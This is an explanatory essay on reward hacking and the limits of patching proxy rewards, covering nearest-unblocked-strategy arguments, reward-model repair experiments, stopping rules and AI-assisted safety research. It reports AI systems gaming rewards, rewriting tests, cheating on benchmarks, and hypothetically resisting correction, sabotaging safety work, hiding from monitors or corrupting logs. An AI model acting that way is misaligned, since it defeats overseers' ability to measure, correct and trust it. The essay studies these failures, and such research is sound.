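Even with enough data, a repair may only redirect the optimizer. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a system prevented from taking its favourite bad action will usually choose the most similar action that the patch doesn't cover. It imagines an AI built to make people happy, whose programmers keep adding penalties:

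1. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that.
2. It switches to cocaine, so they penalize every prohibited drug.
3. It starts to design a new drug, so they penalize forcing any mind-altering drug on people.
4. It plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, then to pay other people to do it. The programmers penalize both.
5. It plans an advertising campaign for heroin, so they penalize persuading people to use drugs.

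The AI then behaves well for a while. Later, it becomes capable enough to resist further changes and discovers that it can alter people's brains directly.

The argument applies only when the system searches for actions that serve its goal, the range of possible actions is too large for anyone to list, and the goal leaves out part of what people value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, programmers could ban a move completely because there are only nine squares. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees in a comment on the article that this kind of patching looks hopeless, but he expects sensible developers to avoid designs that need it.

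A learned reward model might do better than a list of bans if it can generalize. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one. A robot that only follows bans would need a separate ban for each colour, while one that learns from them might learn not to break vases, and perhaps eventually to avoid other kinds of damage. A commenter objects that the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one, such as doing whatever makes people press the reward button.

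### A repaired reward model that failed again

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model could generalize in this way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, they trained a language model to write counselling replies, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's scores kept rising, but an outside benchmark score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start.

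The researchers had a list of 20 faults that the reward model seemed to encourage. They made about 15,000 new comparisons in which a reply with none of the faults beat a reply with at least one, added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. When they optimized against the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the new faults were mostly different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data had risen only from 78.5% to 78.6%, so that test would not have predicted the outcome.

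This fits the argument about nearby faults. But the repair used no new judgements, and every preferred reply had to score well on the old reward model, so faults the researchers hadn't yet found could pass into the new data.

More frequent patches worked better. In the paper's main method, a second language model reads 32 replies every five training steps and can add a penalty for a fault that recurs. A third model then checks every reply for the penalized faults. The table gives the benchmark scores, which use a different scale for each task.

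| Task and reward | Peak | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller, but didn't eliminate it. 200 steps are too few to show how long the benefit lasts. The method also catches only faults that appear in several of the sampled replies, so it could easily miss a rare but serious one.

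Other developers have run into a similar series of faults. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards for critiques resembling those written by people. The researchers first measured how many of the human points the model covered, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also accounted for irrelevant critiques, and it learned to repeat the same critique. They then added a check for repetition.

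A model can also return to an exploit after switching to honest work. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model training on coding problems was allowed to change the tests. Its first attempts to rewrite them mostly failed, so it began solving the problems instead. When that earned too little reward, it went back to rewriting the tests, this time more effectively. A pause in cheating is therefore weak evidence that a repair has worked.

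### Faults that reviewers cannot see

Somebody could see the faults in these experiments, but John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that the greatest danger comes from faults nobody sees. His example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors and silence others. The dashboard looks better over time, while customers have more and more trouble that nobody records.

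Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback has the same effect. Training discourages mistakes that reviewers catch and may reward those they miss, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones that reviewers overlook. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone and isn't especially capable.

Reviewers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap, perfectly working fusion generator, and nobody thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. Slow feedback also hides problems. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have needed decades to reveal the damage to people. In the chatbot example, this would be like noticing the failure after thousands of days.

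### Whether reviewers can catch up

Defenders of revision can reply that reviewers learn from each round. Once reviewers know that a reward model gives higher scores to replies starting with "Okay", they can look for other stock openings. They can also improve their instructions, as Bai and colleagues planned to do.

Suppose a reward model has 100 faults and reviewers can recognize 80 of them. Each round, they fix half of the faults they can recognize. In one version of this example, they never learn to recognize the other 20. In another, they learn to recognize a quarter of the remaining hidden faults each round.

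| Rounds | Faults left without learning (hidden) | Faults left with learning (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (20) | 100 (20) |
| 2 | 40 (20) | 38 (11) |
| 4 | 25 (20) | 16 (6) |
| 8 | 20 (20) | 4 (2) |

Revision can eventually remove all the faults if reviewers learn, but otherwise it removes only most of them, and nearly all those left are hidden. Suppose that stronger optimization creates ten new faults each round, two of them hidden. The number of hidden faults then grows by two every round without learning, while the total levels off at about 28 with it. Lasting success therefore depends on whether reviewers learn faster than new faults appear.

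Some evidence suggests that a few corrections can greatly improve a faulty measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with faulty reward functions, such as one that rewards average traffic speed and so can lead cars to block motorway on-ramps. Its method compares the optimized system's behaviour with that of a reference policy, then mainly lowers the rewards that are too high. Across a set of tasks known for reward hacking, it matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. However, the preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the experiments didn't test the method with reviewers who have blind spots.

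Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) discusses whether a very careful team could gradually make a roughly human-level AI more willing to accept correction. Harms gives the attempt about an 11% chance of success, so the disagreement with Wentworth is over whether it is certain to fail. Harms thinks varied tests, including some in which the AI believes nobody is watching, provide real evidence about what it wants. Wentworth replies that people who rely on such indirect measures are usually mistaken about what they are measuring. He thinks fields with this problem progress mainly when something else exposes failures, such as customers who can recognize a bad product.

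Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute:

- *The turning point in each round.* If revision shrinks the set of faults, each new proxy should withstand more optimization than the last, even with the same amount of data. If patches only redirect the optimizer, the turning point should stop moving. The flattening that Wolf and colleagues found after three rounds slightly favours the second view, but their models were very small.
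- *Independent audits.* Experts with much more time, or with answers that the ordinary reviewers lack, could check the same outputs. If both groups find fewer faults each round, revision is working. If only the ordinary reviewers do, training is selecting for hidden faults.
- *Planted faults.* Researchers could add known faults to a reward model and measure what share reviewers find, how long they take, and whether they improve with practice.
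- *Stronger optimizers.* Researchers could repair a proxy using a weak model's exploits, then train a more capable model against it. If the repairs generalize, the stronger model should have trouble finding new exploits.

The audits would be especially informative if they covered many rounds with human reviewers. Both sides expect the number of reported faults to fall.

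## What delaying the failure is worth

Better measurement often raises the turning point without removing it. Suppose a remedy increases it from 4 nats to 16, as halving b does in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. Whether this is enough depends on how soon anybody optimizes past 16 nats and what people do before then.

### How many years a remedy buys

Suppose that the strongest optimization developers can use, counted in nats, doubles every year. If it is 4 nats now, it will be 8 next year and 16 the year after, so the remedy buys two years. In general,

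time gained = doubling time × log₂(factor by which the turning point rises).

| Usable optimization doubles every | Turning point doubled | Quadrupled | Raised 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |

If doubling happens twice as fast, a remedy gains developers half as much time. At one doubling a year, they need another remedy of the same strength every two years to stay ahead.

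The result depends heavily on the assumption that nats grow exponentially. In best-of-n, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats, so a developer who doubled the number every year would take about 17 years to get from 4 nats to 16. Reinforcement learning has no fixed relation like this between computing power and divergence, and could pass the new turning point much sooner.

### Stopping before the turning point

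If a task needs only 10 nats of optimization, a turning point at 16 nats does no harm as long as the developer stops before reaching it. Stopping in time is difficult because the proxy's score keeps rising past that point.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule with a guarantee. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. All possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which reward rises fastest. The proxy's error is the angle between its arrow and the true reward's. The developer has to know that this angle is at most θ. The rule works as follows:

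1. Training starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's arrow. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too.
2. The path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn to run along it. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, because the path is now at some angle φ to the proxy's arrow.
3. The true reward's arrow could be up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ to the path. If this is more than 90°, continuing might lower the true reward.
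4. Training therefore stops once φ + θ exceeds 90°. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate.

A better measure lets the developer safely optimize further. If θ is 30°, training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum, but if θ is 10°, training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of its maximum.

The rule is a form of worst-case scoring in which the proxy set contains every reward function within θ of the proxy. If the developer sets θ too low, the true goal may lie outside this set, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Setting θ too high only makes training stop too soon.

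Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, given that about four out of five experiments had no fall to prevent. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

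The researchers knew the true reward in their simulations, so they could calculate the angle. For real proxies, they suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgement. But experts can overlook the same faults that the proxy fails to measure, and the estimate would then be too low.

Developers can instead stop training when an outside test of quality gets worse. *EvalStop* (2026) compared this approach with rules that use no outside test. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the runs that were exploiting their reward, and cut short 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut short about 65% of the healthy runs. Stopping based on the outside test cut short 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward. The outside test is also a proxy, so this method works only for faults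 that the test can detect.

### Using the time to build better measures

In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that AI systems should do much of the work of making later systems safe. Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and another in which AI that people can already use safely helps them do safety research, judge risks and slow development when necessary. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

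Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but still unable to take over, given people's precautions. Extra time in that period would be especially valuable because AI could do much more with it.

However, the same AI systems might also shorten the delay. If AI makes safety research five times as fast, a two-year delay yields ten years' worth of research. But if AI also makes usable optimization double five times as fast, the same remedy delays the failure by only 0.4 years, which yields two years' worth of research, the same as without AI. The gain therefore depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up optimization.

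Carlsmith acknowledges that the sweet spot may not exist, because any system capable enough to help with safety research might already be capable enough to take over. Even if it does exist, people may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good, or an AI that wants power may sabotage it. Carlsmith also accepts that people have good reason to doubt a developer who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment.

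In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth objects to treating the safe level of capability as a single threshold. The level a company could handle if it did everything right may be far above the level it would handle in practice, and everyone's survival also depends on other developers. The same applies to a turning point, since a careful developer who stops at 15 nats gains little if a competitor goes on to 30 and causes a disaster.

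Another critic, in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, points out that many things have to go right for the plan to succeed. Progress has to be slow enough, and AI has to be good at safety research during that time. People need well-specified goals and ways to verify the results. The problem has to be solvable in this way, and nobody else may build a dangerous system in the meantime. If these are five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. It would be higher if meeting one condition made the others more likely.

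There is now some experimental evidence that AI can help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each fault, five agents invented training methods to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The top-scoring method for every fault also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains largely carried over to longer test conversations and to bigger models.

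Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people couldn't. The best AI result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is likely to overstate how well the method works (the optimizer's curse).

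When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, which supports using several measures. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

People chose the benchmarks before the agents started, so the experiment is good evidence that AI can fix faults people already know how to measure, but weak evidence that it can build measures for other faults.

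Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this second kind of work to go wrong even if the AI doesn't want to sabotage it. Like Wentworth, they expect training on human approval to leave in place the errors that reviewers miss. Copies of a model also share weights and training data, so many studies may repeat the same mistake, and anyone who counted them as independent would be far too confident.

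In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They see two possible solutions, though neither works reliably yet. Developers could train AI on research that people can check and hope the skill carries over to research they can't, or they could divide hard judgements into parts that people can check.

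### Failures that come early enough to warn

A delayed failure may still happen early enough for people to recover from it, and it may show them what to fix. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, said the attack on Hugging Face might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control.

Cotra's reason is that the agents were unusual in being capable of a long and sophisticated attack but seemingly uninterested in hiding it from people. Later agents will probably pay more attention to human observers. They might corrupt the logs that investigators rely on, reason in a form that nobody can read, or do their damage entirely inside a company, so that outsiders never hear of it. Even this attack could have been misunderstood, since only three people investigated it, over six days.

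If Cotra is right, clear warnings come only from systems that are strong enough to fail visibly but too weak or careless to hide the failure. A remedy that delays failure preserves the warning if the failure still happens within this range, but may lose it if the failure happens later.

A warning also has to change what people do. Platformer reported that METR's findings and two accounts of the attack, one by Cotra, had prompted new discussion of how to pace frontier AI development. But Nate Soares (2022) argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that COVID-19 was a severe warning about pandemics, and governments still did too little to prepare for worse ones. The writer Gwern, quoted by a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, says a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an incident is a warning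 or a minor bug, because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that warnings now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that almost nobody is working out how to use them. Developers could prepare by agreeing in advance which failures would halt a training run, making it harder to explain a failure away afterwards.

### How delay can make the failure worse

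A remedy can hide a fault until the optimizer is much stronger. Suppose that a failure today would do one unit of harm and lead developers to repair the fault. If they delay it, it will do H units of harm unless somebody repairs the fault first, which has probability q. Delay then lowers the expected harm only if

(1 − q) × H < 1.

If the later failure would do twice as much harm as the earlier one, delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a timely repair is above 50%. If it would do ten times as much, the chance has to be above 90%. This leaves out the useful work the system does in the meantime, which counts in favour of delay. But people are less likely to look for a fault that has stopped causing visible trouble, so delay may lower the chance of a timely repair.

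A remedy that works well may also encourage people to rely on the proxy more. If it cuts serious errors from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 10,000, and the developer responds by increasing decisions from one million to 20 million, serious errors rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Carlsmith lists a related worry, that handing more work to AI could weaken people's understanding and control even if the AI behaves broadly as intended.

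The remaining failures can also become harder to see. Cotra gives the example of a developer who uses a monitor to find cheating during training and discards those attempts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed honestly, 100 succeed by cheating in ways the monitor catches, and 20 succeed by cheating in ways it misses. Discarding the 100 cuts the share of cheating among rewarded attempts from 29% to 6%, but the only cheating that training still rewards is the kind the monitor misses. If that kind becomes more common, the monitor won't detect the increase.

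Shelving a model that misbehaves creates a weaker form of the same pressure. The developer tries a different training method, and may settle on one that leaves the problem in place but undetected. Cotra recommends fixing the tasks that reward cheating, and perhaps returning to a version of the model from before the cheating began. Cotra also advises developers to keep their tools for detecting problems separate from those for calculating rewards.

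### A test that nobody can repeat

The most serious objection to delay concerns failures that people can't recover from. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into the period before AI is strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction and the period after. Developers can test their methods safely only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

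Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to letting a colleague called Bob play dictator of a town to test whether he would make a trustworthy real one. Bob knows the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it has real power. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would see through it, so the test still doesn't cover the system that matters.

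People might hope to correct mistakes After as well. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the counterexample of Viking 1, a Mars lander that could receive new software from Earth. In 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers couldn't send a fix because they never regained contact. Similarly, developers can retrain a faulty AI only while they control its training.

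By this argument, if a measurement-side remedy moves the turning point from Before to After, it turns a failure that people could have learned from into one that they can't survive. Gradual progress doesn't remove the danger because, as a commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, lessons from Before still have to carry over to After.

Critics mostly accept that some failures would be final, but dispute how much people can learn before one happens. In a passage quoted under *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. AI researcher Sam Marks replies in the same discussion that each new level of capability brings some risk of an irrecoverable disaster, and that work with weaker systems can lower this risk substantially. Suppose there are five such levels with a 10% risk at each. The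 total risk is 41%, or 23% if preparation halves the risk at each level. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has not explained why preparation should help so little.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a similar criticism of the book, saying that one of the questions Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is what will happen before the first superhuman system. The examples of Bob and the lander show that success in safe tests may not carry over, but they can't show how often that will happen, because it depends on how similar the systems are Before and After. Delay is very valuable if the systems are similar, because people can use the time to learn from weaker ones, but otherwise it gives people more time to reach the wrong conclusions.

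### Numbers that nobody has measured

The estimate of two years requires two numbers that nobody has measured for the most capable systems:

- *The growth of usable optimization.* The doubling time in nats is an assumption, and it may differ between training methods.
- *The turning point for the true goal.* Experiments have located turning points mostly for small models and against imperfect gold scores.

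Deciding whether the two years are worth having requires several other numbers that nobody has measured: how much AI speeds up the search for better measures compared with how much it speeds up optimization, the chance that developers will repair a hidden fault in time, how much more harm a later failure would do, and the level of capability at which failures become irrecoverable. One commenter on *The Problem*, an online essay on the dangers of superhuman AI, estimated that a three-year window for working with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. A different view of how well lessons from that window carry over could change the estimate completely.

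Developers could measure some of these numbers now. For each new model, they could optimize a copy in a closed setting past the point where independent experts judge that its answers start to get worse, and publish how many nats it took to reach that point. Comparing this limit with the optimization used in ordinary training would show how much further they could go before quality falls. Repeating the test over several generations of models would show whether better measures are raising the limit faster than developers are increasing optimization.
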